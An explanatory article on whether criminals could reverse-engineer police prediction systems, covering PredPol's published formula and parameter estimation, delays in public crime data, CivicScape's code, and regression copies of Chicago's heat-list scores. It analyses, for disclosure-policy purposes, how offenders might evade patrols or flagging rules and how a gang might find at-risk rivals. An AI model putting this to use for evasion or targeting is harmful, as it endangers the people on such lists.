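# Can criminals reverse-engineer police prediction systems? The risk from publishing police data

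## What do police prediction systems do, and what could an offender learn about them?

Predictive policing is the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Police have long mapped recent crimes and sent officers to the clusters. Newer systems automate this work by searching past records for patterns and using them to list places or people for officers to attend to. In *Stuck in a Pattern*, a survey of the field for the research group Upturn, Robinson and Koepke (2016) called "predictive policing" a marketing term and preferred "forecasting", because the software gives general odds and cannot predict a particular crime.

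Much about these systems is secret. Vendors treat their methods as trade secrets and sometimes withhold them even from the departments that buy the systems. Some agencies also argue that people who knew enough about a system could work around it. When the Associated Press requested records under Texas law, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol, claimed that releasing them would let private citizens "anticipate weaknesses in a police department, avoid detection, jeopardize officer safety", as Tau and Burke (2025) reported in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*. The strength of that argument depends on what outsiders can find out and what an offender could do with it.

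### Places and people

The term "predictive policing" came into wide use in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. By 2013 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had sorted the methods into four categories: predicting where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed a crime already recorded. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), two broad types emerged in practice, one focused on places and the other on people.

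A place-based forecast predicts where and when crime is likely, usually as a ranked list of small map squares. PredPol, a commercial system that the LAPD used, marked the 500-by-500-foot squares where it estimated the highest risk of a given type of crime during a given shift. A square that the software recommends for patrol during a shift is called a forecast box.

A person-based score ranks individuals by their predicted risk of committing or suffering a crime. The best-known example is Chicago's "heat list" of people likely to shoot someone or be shot. With a product called Beware, an officer could search for a person or an address and get a numerical threat score with a green, yellow or red level. The software drew on police records, social media and files from commercial data brokers. Robinson and Koepke found no published source that made clear what the score was supposed to measure.

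The Border Patrol uses roadside cameras to read number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then tip off local police, who stop the car for speeding or a dangling air freshener. The program is hard to classify because it singles out individuals, as a person-based score does, but is meant to identify drivers who are smuggling something now.

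### What is in use in 2026

Several of the best-known police prediction systems have closed. The LAPD ended LASER, a program aimed at gun violence, in 2019, after its inspector general found inconsistencies in how the program selected individuals and kept them in the system. Chicago shelved its list in January 2020. *Predictive Policing Explained* (2020), a guide by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that has campaigned for disclosure, reports both closures. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) cited a Wired report that the company would cease operations at the end of that year. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, had hired its engineers.

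Place-based forecasting has continued under other names. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter, which forecasts each day where to patrol for "Part 1" crimes, the FBI's category of serious offences, according to the company's *ResourceRouter FAQs*. The company claims that adoption has more than doubled and names the South Bend police as a user. The New York Police Department built its own algorithms and began using them in 2013. Few such programs survive in Germany, but *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* describes a police unit there that still runs a burglary forecast its own data scientists wrote.

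Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted at least 33 police forces in Britain that have used prediction or profiling systems, 32 of them for geographic forecasts. The count includes both past and present use. A September 2026 campaign notice from Open Rights Group, *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, lists crime-predicting tools among those the Metropolitan Police currently use.

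Recent news in the United States is about systems that flag individuals. *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington State and Texas. In one case an agent reviewed a man's financial activity and passed the result to police in Montana, who stopped him, ostensibly over an obstructed number plate. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a pattern-analysis feature from Flock Safety, a private camera company, that alerts police when cameras in several states detect a suspect vehicle. The American Civil Liberties Union puts the number of Flock cameras at around 120,000. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a tool called ELITE that maps possible deportation targets and attaches a confidence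 score to each address. According to *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026), an officer who had relied on ELITE for a raid testified that he did not know what evidence its recommendations were based on.

Nobody outside these agencies knows how well flagging drivers works, and insiders disagree. One former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of his stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful interdiction that was based on number-plate patterns alone.

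### From a crime report to the roll call

The best-documented place-based system is the one that Mohler, Short and colleagues tested in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). The trial ran in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the researchers founded PredPol, so they had a stake in the results, but the paper describes how the system works in unusual detail.

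Suppose a resident of one of those divisions comes home in the evening, finds a window forced and calls the police. An officer's report goes into the records management system, the department's main database. Once an hour, a program on the police server encrypts the address, date, time and crime type of each new report and sends them to a remote server, which converts the address to map coordinates. At four in the morning, the model uses the past 365 days of reports to re-estimate its parameters, the numerical settings that determine how it weighs its inputs. It then scores every 150-by-150-metre square. A square ranks high if it had many crimes over the year or if some of them were very recent, so last night's burglary can raise the rank of its square by morning.

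The top 20 squares become the forecast boxes. Before the shift, a commander prints a map of the boxes and their nearest cross streets from a website, and officers receive it at the roll-call briefing. The boxes covered from 0.38% of the largest division's area to 1.32% of the smallest's. In the smallest division, on days when officers were not working from the software's boxes, those boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries and vehicle crimes, compared with about 1% expected for boxes placed at random.

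Commanders encouraged officers to "get in the box" when they had time between calls, and left the tactics to them. A forecast therefore differs from deployment, which is where officers actually go. ResourceRouter manages patrols more actively. As Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) explain in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, a paper partly by SoundThinking staff, each box has a 15-minute timer. After a visit, the software can block the box for a set period so that officers must patrol others before they return. It also logs where officers went and for how long.

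### Four things an outsider might learn

Reverse-engineering a police prediction system could mean learning its general method, its parameters, its output data or the police deployment that follows. Each would help an offender in a different way.

Mohler and colleagues published the general method behind their forecasts, including the equations. A burglar who worked through the paper would learn that a burglary raises the forecast for its own block for a while, and that the forecast stays high for blocks that had many burglaries over the past year. Many burglars could guess this, and the paper doesn't include tonight's forecast.

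Parameters are the numbers that turn the outline into a calculation. In the Los Angeles model, they set how strongly a new crime raises the risk and how quickly the effect fades. A burglar could not use these numbers alone, but combining them with the method and the input data (the crime reports that the model learns from) allows reconstruction, which means building an exact or approximate copy of the model from information available to outsiders. The Border Patrol's system illustrates the difference between method and parameters. Tau and Burke could report that the algorithm considers routes and that agents regard quick trips to the border as suspicious. They could not determine exactly how the system defines a quick turnaround or an odd route, which would matter far more to a smuggler than the general idea.

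Output data are what the model produces. For a place-based system, this is the list of boxes, and someone who found a printout would know the boxes without understanding the method. The list is out of date when the next shift begins. A person-based score is attached to a name and can stay informative for much longer.

Most burglars would want to know about deployment, which the other three only partly reveal. In a hypothetical division with 20 boxes and a 12-hour shift, officers might spend four hours patrolling inside the boxes between calls, one car at a time. A police car would then be present for four of the shift's 240 box-hours, or 1.7%, which averages one minute per hour in each box. A burglar would learn more from a lookout on the corner, who could see whether a patrol car was there, than from a perfect copy of the list, which would show only where one was somewhat more likely to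 appear.

### Who would want to know

An opportunist who tries car doors on the way home does not plan far enough ahead to use any of this, but organised burglars and smugglers might. They repeat their crimes, have money and time to prepare, and lose a great deal when police catch them. CBP's argument about avoiding detection makes most sense for offenders like these. A burglary crew would look for boxes and patrols, while a smuggler would look for the rule that triggers a flag.

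Disclosing a list like Chicago's could also endanger the people on it. Chicago's list covered likely victims as well as likely offenders, and it drew on records of who had been arrested with whom. A gang could use such records to choose a rival to target or to find him through his associates.

People who want to hold the police to account use the same techniques. Journalists at The Markup checked Geolitica's forecasts against recorded crime. Einarsson and colleagues recount how Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 that a forecast trained on drug arrests can reinforce itself, because officers go where past arrests were made, make more arrests there, and are sent back on the basis of the new records. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* uses Chicago's public crime records, partly because a deployed system would take the same records as its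 input. Civil-rights groups have had less information to work with. Upturn's 2016 survey of the 50 largest US police forces found that at least 20 had used a predictive system, most of them with no apparent policy to govern it. The Brennan Center had to sue New York's police for documents.

This overlap is the main difficulty for disclosure policy. The Associated Press used permit applications to find hidden Border Patrol cameras in Arizona, and its photographer visited the sites. A smuggler could have requested the same documents, and a rule that blocked smugglers from getting them would also have blocked the reporters.

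### Deterrence, displacement and gaming

A burglar who learns that a street lies in a forecast box may decide not to break in for fear of being caught, which is called deterrence. Or the burglar may avoid the police by choosing another street, another night or another kind of theft, which is called displacement. Police hope for deterrence, but if displacement is common, the case for keeping the boxes secret is stronger, because burglars can use the forecast to find where patrols are thin.

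Ordinary hot-spot patrols concentrate officers in small high-crime areas. A 2018 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Einarsson and colleagues quote, found strong evidence that these patrols reduce crime in the short term "without simply displacing crime into areas immediately surrounding targeted locations". But that finding covers only the adjoining streets and comes from studies of patrols in general, so it doesn't show what a crew with the list would do.

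Gaming is changing one's behaviour to get a better decision from a system without changing what the system exists to detect. For example, a smuggler might keep carrying drugs but change route so that the algorithm no longer flags the car. This can backfire. A former CBP official told Tau and Burke that the agency also used its analysis to look for drivers who seemed to be avoiding checkpoints on purpose. Filing false crime reports to steer patrols elsewhere is a different attack, because it corrupts the input data and the offender does not need to learn what the model has forecast.

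## Can an outsider rebuild a forecast of crime locations from public data?

Many American cities post their crime reports online, and PredPol's founders published the equations behind their forecasts. With both, an outsider can calculate a list of forecast boxes. The list will probably match the police's own in places where crime has been high for a long time. It will miss some boxes that rank high because of a burglary the night before, which may not appear in the public data for a week or more.

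### The published formula

The method comes from earthquake research. An earthquake makes further quakes nearby more likely for a while, and burglaries cluster in a similar way because burglars return to houses and streets they already know. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), Mohler, Short and colleagues fitted an earthquake model to 5,376 residential burglaries in Los Angeles. They attributed about 13% of the burglaries to an earlier burglary nearby, and the extra risk peaked within a day or two.

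The version that Mohler and colleagues used in their field trial is simpler. It calculates a risk for each box, meaning the number of crimes to expect there per day:

risk in a box = µ + the sum, over past crimes in that box, of θω × exp(−ω × days since the crime)

- µ (mu) is the box's background rate, the daily number of crimes to expect there if nothing has happened recently. It is high where the past year brought many crimes.
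- θ (theta) is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off. If θ is 0.3, ten burglaries lead to about three more. It has to stay below 1, or the chain of crimes would never die out.
- ω (omega) sets how fast the extra risk fades. If ω is 0.1 per day, the extra risk halves about every seven days.
- exp is the exponential function. Here it equals 1 at the moment of the crime and shrinks towards zero as the days pass.

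Each box has its own µ, but all boxes share the same θ and ω. A crime immediately raises the risk in its box by θ times ω, and the extra risk over all the following days adds up to θ.

The formula's only input is the record of incidents in each area, with no demographics or arrest profiles, according to *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), an independent study that used the formula in its experiments. The only data an outsider needs are therefore the type, place and time of each crime, which a city's open-data portal usually lists.

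The trial's settings are public too, including the 150-metre boxes, the 365 days of reports and the 20 boxes per shift. The researchers chose the box size to match a city block in one Los Angeles division and then used it everywhere else. They call the choice of 365 days subjective.

### Estimating the numbers from a year of reports

Crime reports do not show whether one burglary led to another, so θ cannot be found by counting. Mohler and colleagues instead estimate it with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing the missing information and updating the parameters.

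The procedure starts with rough guesses for µ, θ and ω. It then divides the responsibility for each of the year's crimes between the background rate and the earlier crimes in the same box. Suppose that on the day of a burglary, the current guesses put the box's background rate at 0.02 and the extra risk from one earlier burglary at 0.03. The procedure counts the new burglary as 40% background and 60% aftershock.

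Next, the procedure uses these shares to improve the guesses. If the aftershock shares of 1,000 crimes add up to 300, the new θ is 0.3. If the average wait between a crime and its aftershocks is ten days, weighting each pair by its share, the new ω is 1/10, or 0.1 per day. If the background shares in a box add up to 7.3 crimes over 365 days, its new µ is 0.02 per day. The procedure then recalculates the shares with the new numbers, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

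A programmer who works from the paper has to settle at least one ambiguity. The printed equation for updating µ sums the background shares of all the boxes, although the risk formula gives each box its own µ. This is a small obstacle. In 2016 the statistician Kristian Lum re-derived the procedure and wrote a Python version that others have since used.

A week's delay in the data changes θ, ω and µ little, because they summarise a whole year. The delay matters much more when the outsider puts these parameters back into the formula to rank tonight's boxes.

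### Two boxes and a week's delay

To see why, suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. Box A has a background rate of 0.05 and no recent crime. Box B has a background rate of 0.02 but had burglaries yesterday and the day before.

| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate µ | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Extra risk from a crime one day ago | 0 | 0.027 |
| Extra risk from a crime two days ago | 0 | 0.025 |
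| Risk calculated from current reports | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| Risk calculated from reports a week late | 0.050 | 0.020 |

The police rank B first. An outsider who has the right formula and parameters but gets the data a week late has no record of either burglary, and so ranks A first. Six days later, both burglaries are in the public data, but B's risk has fallen to 0.048 and the police now rank A first too. The outsider can work out that B was ranked first only after it has lost that position.

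An outsider can therefore easily rebuild the forecast for lasting hot spots like A, but would struggle with short-lived ones like B. The risks of crime are also small in absolute terms. Even at its peak, B would have crime on only about 7 days in 100.

### How many boxes a late copy would miss

The Los Angeles trial gives some idea of how many real boxes resemble B, and therefore how much the delay matters. In the Southwest Division, Mohler and colleagues found that, on average, 97% of the algorithm's boxes came up again for the same shift the next day, 75% after 15 days and 62% after 30 days.

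An outsider whose data stop 15 days ago can roughly reproduce the list the police had then. If the copy were otherwise exact, about 15 of its 20 boxes would match tonight's list, or about 12 if the data were a month old. Other errors would lower these figures, which come from one division and three kinds of property crime.

Delays of this length are realistic. In 2017 the Los Angeles portal updated about once a week and covered crimes through the previous month, while the software in the trial had received new reports every hour. A city could also lengthen the delay on purpose.

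The boxes that stay in the forecast for a month are mostly places with a high background rate. Anyone can find those without the formula by counting a year of reports on a map. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) used Chicago's public records to trace the city's hot spots from 2001 to 2022. The formula improves on a simple map mainly because of how it weighs recent crimes, so an outsider with old data loses most of that advantage.

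### Running the algorithm on Oakland and Los Angeles

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes the best-known run of PredPol's published algorithm by outsiders, which tested whether biased police records would produce biased forecasts. Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm to Oakland's records of drug crime. For every day of 2011, they calculated a predicted rate for each square of the city, and they counted how often the algorithm would have flagged each one. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

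The data came from OpenOakland, a volunteer group that had collected the police department's crime reports. The study therefore shows that two researchers could run the algorithm without help from the police or access to the company's software. It does not show how closely a copy would match a live system. The Markup later noted that the study "did not involve actual predictions", so it had no real PredPol forecasts to compare with its own. PredPol also did not forecast drug crime.

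Lum answered that last objection in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The researchers had picked drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. Lum added that any reasonable machine-learning model would have made very similar predictions from the same records. Where that is true, outsiders could copy a forecast without knowing the vendor's formula. It may not be true of other crimes, because the Oakland drug records were unusually lopsided. Two parts of the city had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, so almost any method would have flagged the same squares. Burglaries and car crimes in the Los Angeles trial were much more widely spread.

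Activists came closer to copying a system in use. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Visualizing Predictive Policing in Los Angeles* (2017) combined Lum's code with the city's public crime data. The group divided the city into 500-by-500-foot squares and calculated 12 boxes for each police division on each day from 2012 to 2015. The group said it wanted to show where the real boxes had been.

The draft is unfinished and reports no comparison with the real boxes. The group could have done a small check, because the LAPD's Pacific Division posted its boxes on Twitter and Facebook for part of October 2014. The group used these posts only to work out that each division probably had 12 boxes a day.

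The Markup later obtained 7.8 million PredPol predictions for 70 jurisdictions, which the company had left on an unsecured server. The files gave the date, time and location of each predicted box between 2018 and 2021. Someone could use them for a much larger check by running the published formula on a city's public data for the same dates and counting the matches. The Markup used the files to study which neighbourhoods the software targeted, so its analysis does not include that count.

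### What CivicScape released

In 2017 the company CivicScape went further than PredPol and put code for its forecasting software on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey who chaired its board, told Government Technology that the company did not want to ask people to trust an algorithm built "behind closed doors".

CivicScape also listed its inputs: recent crimes, weather, census areas, and complaints to 311, the telephone line for non-emergency city services. The software gave every area about three blocks in radius a risk score for each hour. To calculate the score, it averaged the outputs of a group of neural networks, models that learn patterns by adjusting large numbers of parameters, giving more weight to those that had recently performed well. Each network learned from a different random sample of the crime data.

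An outsider cannot get the forecast from this design's code alone. The parameters come from training the networks on a particular city's data, and the weights in the average change with how well each network predicts. Two people who ran the same code with different random samples could get somewhat different scores. CivicScape acknowledged that some cities did not publish the crime data at all.

The public code also differed from what the police used. Ciston, Mann and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* and concluded that it was a demonstration version, without any police department's data or custom settings. They still learned a good deal about the design. For Philadelphia, the code counted complaints about graffiti, illegal dumping and abandoned vehicles but left out potholes and rodents. They questioned why complaints about street trees should affect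 where to send the police.

The release was therefore more useful for criticising the software than for reproducing its scores. A critic can object to the use of tree complaints without knowing the scores for a given night, but a burglar who wanted those scores would need the police department's data and settings, which CivicScape did not release.

### Forecasting crime without copying the police

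Newer research forecasts crime from public data without using a police vendor's method. In 2022 Victor Rotaru and colleagues built a model from Chicago's public records of violent and property crime. It uses patterns in how crimes in one part of the city tend to precede crimes in another, and it forecasts about a week ahead for squares roughly 1,000 feet across. At that range the model does not need last night's reports, so a short publication delay would affect it less.

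However, the model forecasts crime, not a police department's decisions. According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), no department had deployed it, so the police had no forecasts from it that an outsider could reproduce. A burglar who ran such a model would learn where crime was likely, but could infer where the police expected it only by assuming that their software gave similar results.

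In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) tried to forecast crime on a timescale closer to a patrol shift. They used crime records for 2019 to 2023 from the open-data portals of Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia to predict which cells of 0.2 square kilometres would have a crime in the next 12 hours. Each cell was about nine times the area of a PredPol box, but between 98% and 99.4% of the cells still had no crime in an average 12-hour period, which leaves a model few examples of crime to learn from.

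The study compared forecasts based on the previous two days with forecasts based on the previous 14. The longer history worked better for violent crime, but the two-day history worked better for property crime. A public data set that runs a week late lacks those two days. The study used complete archives of past crimes, so this delay did not affect it, but it would affect someone trying to forecast tonight's burglaries.

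Besides crime reports, their best results also needed census data, which are public, and counts of visitors to shops, restaurants and other places, which came from a company that collects location data from mobile phones. A forecaster with only the free data would do somewhat worse.

### What the public records leave out

An outsider who has the right formula still has to rebuild the police's input data, and small differences can move a crime from one box to another. Cities commonly publish an approximate location, such as the block, to protect victims' privacy. If a city moved each address 50 metres along an east–west street, about one crime in three would land in the wrong box in a grid of 150-metre boxes.

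Some errors are much larger. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition found crimes at 4th and Hill in downtown Los Angeles that the public data had placed at an intersection with the same street names in Santa Monica. The police's software might make the same mistake. In the field trial, it used Google's service to locate the original addresses. An outsider would have to reproduce any location errors the software made to match its forecast exactly.

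The outsider also has to know which crimes to include. The Los Angeles trial used burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The trial in Kent, England, added robbery, criminal damage and violence, including sexual offences. The Markup found that PredPol's later customers differed in the crimes they chose to predict. If a city withholds records of some offences to protect victims, an outsider cannot copy a forecast that relies on those records.

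An outsider can make mistakes even when the list of crime types is published. The Coalition had to pick the relevant police codes by their names. Its table has two lines for burglary, with different codes but the same count, and no line for car theft, one of the three crimes it meant to include. It is unclear from the draft whether this is a typing error or a mistake in the calculation.

The position of the grid also matters. If eight burglaries happen near a street corner in the middle of a box, that box gets all eight and may rank first. If the corner is where four boxes meet, each box might get two, and none might make the list. The choice of unit can also shift the boxes. A 500-foot box is 152.4 metres wide, so a grid of 500-foot boxes and a grid of 150-metre boxes drawn from the same starting point will be a whole box apart after about nine and a half kilometres.

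PredPol considered the grid important. In 2016 New York's police ran a trial of commercial forecasting software and told the vendors to use a fixed grid of 300-foot boxes. According to the Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline*, PredPol objected twice that this would make its forecasts less accurate and asked to draw its own grid with boxes of the same size. The police refused because they wanted to evaluate all vendors equally. PredPol left the trial that May, though it gave a reason other than the grid.

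Other settings are harder to guess because they cannot be worked out from the crime data. The Coalition did not know whether the LAPD ranked burglaries and car crimes together or separately, or for certain how many boxes each division received. The published versions of the model also differ. In the 2011 version, a burglary raises the risk at neighbouring addresses, typically within 50 to 100 metres, so the effect can cross into the next box. In the field trial version, it raises the risk only in its own box.

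Systems with more inputs are even harder to copy. For the New York trial, the maker of a rival product called HunchLab asked for the locations of schools, subway entrances, pawn shops, restaurants, laundries and places with liquor licences, among other things. An outsider could find many of these on a public map but would also need to know which ones the final model used and how much weight it gave each.

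### How far two informed forecasters can differ

Each day of the field trial, a police crime analyst and the algorithm separately forecast crime for the same places and shifts, each choosing 20 boxes per shift. Their choices overlapped by 9.1% in the Southwest Division of Los Angeles and by 13.5% and 14.1% in the two Kent divisions, which is about two or three boxes out of 20.

The analysts had access to police records and intelligence, and the one in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the task. But they used their own methods. The Kent analyst relied mainly on where known repeat offenders lived, worked and spent time, while the Los Angeles analysts looked for small clusters of recent crimes. The Los Angeles analyst also kept only 27% of the boxes from one day to the next.

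The overlap is well above chance, since the boxes covered only about 1.3% of the Southwest Division and 0.1% of the Kent divisions, but it is low enough to cast doubt on the idea that any competent forecaster would produce the police's list. It also suggests that publishing the method helps an outsider substantially. An analyst with inside information and a different method shared about two boxes with the algorithm in Los Angeles. An outsider with the exact formula and data 15 days old might share as many as 15, though errors from addresses, grids and settings would lower that number.

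### What coding agents change

Rebuilding a forecast used to require programming and statistical skills, though these were never very rare. A public textbook chapter, *Geospatial risk modeling*, teaches readers to build place-based crime forecasts using Chicago as an example. As of 2026, an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on request, can do most of this work for someone with no training. It can turn the published equations into code, download a city's crime reports and sort them into boxes on a map.

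An agent cannot supply a burglary report the city has not yet published or restore an exact address the city has removed. It also cannot determine from crime reports alone where the police's grid begins. It could try hundreds of grid positions and settings and produce a different list for each, but its user would have no way to tell which list was closest to the police's.

That would change if some of the real boxes became public, as PredPol's did. The agent could then compare its lists with the real ones and keep the grid and settings that matched best. A leak of old boxes would therefore help an outsider more now than when few people could do the programming, although the outsider would still lack data on the latest crimes.

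## Can an outsider work out how a person's risk score is calculated?

In May 2017 Chicago published police risk scores for 398,684 unnamed people, alongside the model's inputs for each person. The scores rated each person's risk of being involved in a shooting. People trying to copy PredPol's forecasts had mostly lacked a list of outputs matched to inputs. Within weeks, analysts had estimated how much each input counted in Chicago's model. Their formulas came close to most of the scores but could not account for some of the highest.

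### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago police began the Strategic Subject List, known informally as the "heat list", in 2012. Its scores ran from 0 to 500 and estimated each person's risk over the next 18 months. Miles Wernick, an engineering professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology, led the team that built it. Federal grants for the list and its successor totalled $3.8 million. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), anyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, even for a minor offence, but a gunshot victim with no arrest record did not.

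The police described the list as a way to choose people for home visits, where they offered social services and warned of heavier penalties for further crimes. The inspector general found that district commanders could also consider a score when selecting repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, and that officers referred to scores in arrest reports from March 2015 onwards.

When the Chicago Sun-Times requested the list under the state's public records law, the department refused, claiming that criminals could use it to "thwart" the police. Chicago magazine noted that this was hard to reconcile with the department's statements that it did not use the list for enforcement. In February 2017 the Illinois attorney general's office found that the refusal broke the law, and three months later the department released the file with names removed. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* page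 listed the eight inputs used to calculate the scores. The department still withheld the weight given to each input, so in June the Sun-Times and three journalists sued for the algorithm itself, as Nonprofit Quarterly reported.

The police may not have had the algorithm to release. Wernick's team calculated the scores from records without names and sent the results back for the department to match to people. In August 2019, when the police decided to close the program, they still had not received the model from the institute. The program ended on 1 November 2019, and the inspector general's review followed in January 2020.

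### Recovering the weights

Linear regression treats a score as a sum. It assumes a starting number, to which each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit, and it finds the amounts that come closest to reproducing the known scores. Statisticians call these amounts weights. Here is an invented list of four people:

| Person | Age | Times shot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 320 |
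| B | 30 | 0 | 280 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 350 |
| D | 40 | 2 | 300 |

A and B differ only in age. Ten extra years cost B 40 points, so each year takes off 4. A and C differ only in that someone has shot C once, which adds 30. Working back from A's score gives a starting number of 400, and the formula is:

score = 400 − 4 × age + 30 × times shot

For D, this gives 400 − 160 + 60 = 300, which matches the list.

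Two real people rarely differ in just one respect, so regression software uses all the records at once and picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. A common measure of fit is the share of the variance, or spread in the scores, that the formula explains. It ranges from 0%, where the formula does no better than giving everyone the average score, to 100%, where it reproduces every score.

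Asher and Arthur (2017) ran a regression on the Chicago file for their New York Times article *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago*. Scores fell by about 40 points for each decade of age, and nobody over 30 had a score of 480 or more. Being the victim of a shooting or an assault affected scores much more than arrests for weapons or drugs. Gang membership, which the police had recorded for 16.3% of the people in the file, had barely any effect. The regression predicted the scores very accurately, but they called their weights approximate because the police had not released everything the algorithm used.

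Upturn did its own analysis before the Times published. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) reported that age explained roughly 89% of the variance in scores. Being shot could still have a large effect on a person's score, because few people on the list had been in a shooting. Chicago magazine put the share involved in a shooting or murder, on either side, at 3.6%. An input that is zero for nearly all of the 398,684 people on the list can add many points to one person's score and still explain little of the variance.

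*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trained several kinds of copy on the same file, deliberately including eight columns that the police said the model did not use, among them race and sex. The copy gave weight to the eight official inputs and none to the others, which supports the police's account of what went into the score. A linear copy had a typical error of about 17 points, equivalent to about four years of age by the Times estimate. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reduced the error to 14 points.

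One of the eight inputs, a "trend in criminal activity" that ranged from −8.2 to 7.3 in the file, was itself calculated, and the police had never explained how. Posadas found that it heavily influenced the scores. An outsider could therefore calculate a score from the published inputs, but not from someone's arrest record.

The file was also easy to misread. Posadas counted 133,474 people for whom it showed no arrests and concluded that the police were wrong to say everyone on the list had an arrest record. The inspector general later found that everyone with a score had at least one arrest. The public columns may have covered only certain offences, so a person whose only arrest was for shoplifting would have looked like someone with none.

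### John Doe's perfect score

One record belonged to a Black teenager from the North Lawndale neighbourhood, whom South Side Weekly called John Doe. He had four drug arrests in four years and had recently been the victim of a beating. He had not been shot and had no arrests for violence or guns. Another 240 people whom the police considered gang-affiliated had similar records. But John Doe's score was 500, which only 153 people in the file shared.

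Other people's places at the top of the list were also puzzling. The Associated Press' *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* (2017) cites a Sun-Times analysis that found 20 of those 153 people had no arrest for a gun crime or a violent crime.

Wernick looked up John Doe in the full data for South Side Weekly and found that his score had been raised because an unusually large number of his co-arrestees had been in shootings. The algorithm first calculated a score from a person's own record, then adjusted it for the people arrested with him. Wernick explained the adjustment with the example of two men whom the police often arrest together. If one has been in the path of a bullet twice and the other only once, the difference is probably luck, and their real risks are more alike than their records suggest.

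No regression on the published file could have shown why John Doe scored 500, because the file didn't record who had been arrested with whom. It also lacked the dates needed to see how each person's incidents were spread over the four years, and Wernick said the past few months mattered most.

Posadas understood that the police had stopped using co-arrests, and there was evidence for this. According to Chicago magazine, the police had said that the model no longer used social networks, only a person's own contacts with law enforcement. The Chicago Office of Inspector General later wrote that training material listing co-arrests as an input was already inaccurate by Version 5, the version with 398,684 scores.

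Other evidence supports Wernick. *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* (Miller, 2016) quotes a Chicago Tribune editorial that listed "the activities of his associates" among the factors in a person's score. The police launched a successor model in January 2019, and its data file had columns for how often the people arrested with someone had been involved in violence. However, the Chicago Police Department did not include these columns among the model's six attributes.

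Both accounts could be right if co-arrests were no longer a listed input but were still used to adjust the scores afterwards, though this is only a guess. Wernick is the better source on John Doe's case, because his team calculated the scores and he checked the full record.

### Why a close fit can miss the top of the list

Tan and colleagues tested whether the Chicago file lacked any inputs to the police risk scores. They built one model to copy the scores and another to predict actual shootings, both from the same columns. A missing input that also helped predict shootings should make both models do badly on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.03 at most, which suggested that little was missing.

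This does not rule out the adjustment that Wernick described. The test measures a pattern across the whole file, and an adjustment that moves a few people a long way might hardly affect it. The share of variance explained has the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 people have scores with a standard deviation of 50 points, and a copy of the formula gets 995 of them exactly right but puts the other five 150 points too low. The copy still explains 95.5% of the variance. But if those five have the highest real scores, anyone using the copy to find the top of the list would probably miss them all.

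The highest scores mattered most in practice. Police officials said about 1,400 people drove the city's gun violence, and Wernick said the purpose was to find a very small group at extreme risk. A copy that is accurate for the other 397,000 people can show that age dominates the scores, which is useful in a public debate, but it would not have helped John Doe find out why police officers saw a 500 next to his name.

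### Could a gang use the model against its rivals?

Jonathan Lewin, the deputy chief in charge of the list, told South Side Weekly that the police had kept the inputs secret to protect the people listed. Adult arrest records were already public. A gang that learned how the algorithm worked might apply it to those records, identify the rival gang members most at risk, and target them.

Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois laughed when she heard this and said she was "kind of speechless". She thought that if this was the reason for the secrecy, the police had been wise to release what they had, and she urged them to release the rest. Lewin still considered the threat credible, but he said the department had weighed it against the value of transparency and decided to publish. He also mentioned the state of public records law, which the attorney general's office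 had just applied against the department.

Whether Lewin's fear was realistic depends partly on which inputs a gang could get. These are rough judgements:

| Input | Could a rival gang find it out? |
|---|---|
| Age at latest arrest | Usually, if the rival is an adult |
| Arrests for violence, weapons or drugs | Usually, if the rival is an adult |
| Times shot | Often, from the news, from gossip or from having fired the shots |
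| Times assaulted | Sometimes |
| Gang affiliation | Yes, perhaps more reliably than the police |
| Trend in criminal activity | Only roughly, since the police did not publish the calculation |
| Shootings among co-arrestees | Partly, from knowing his friends |

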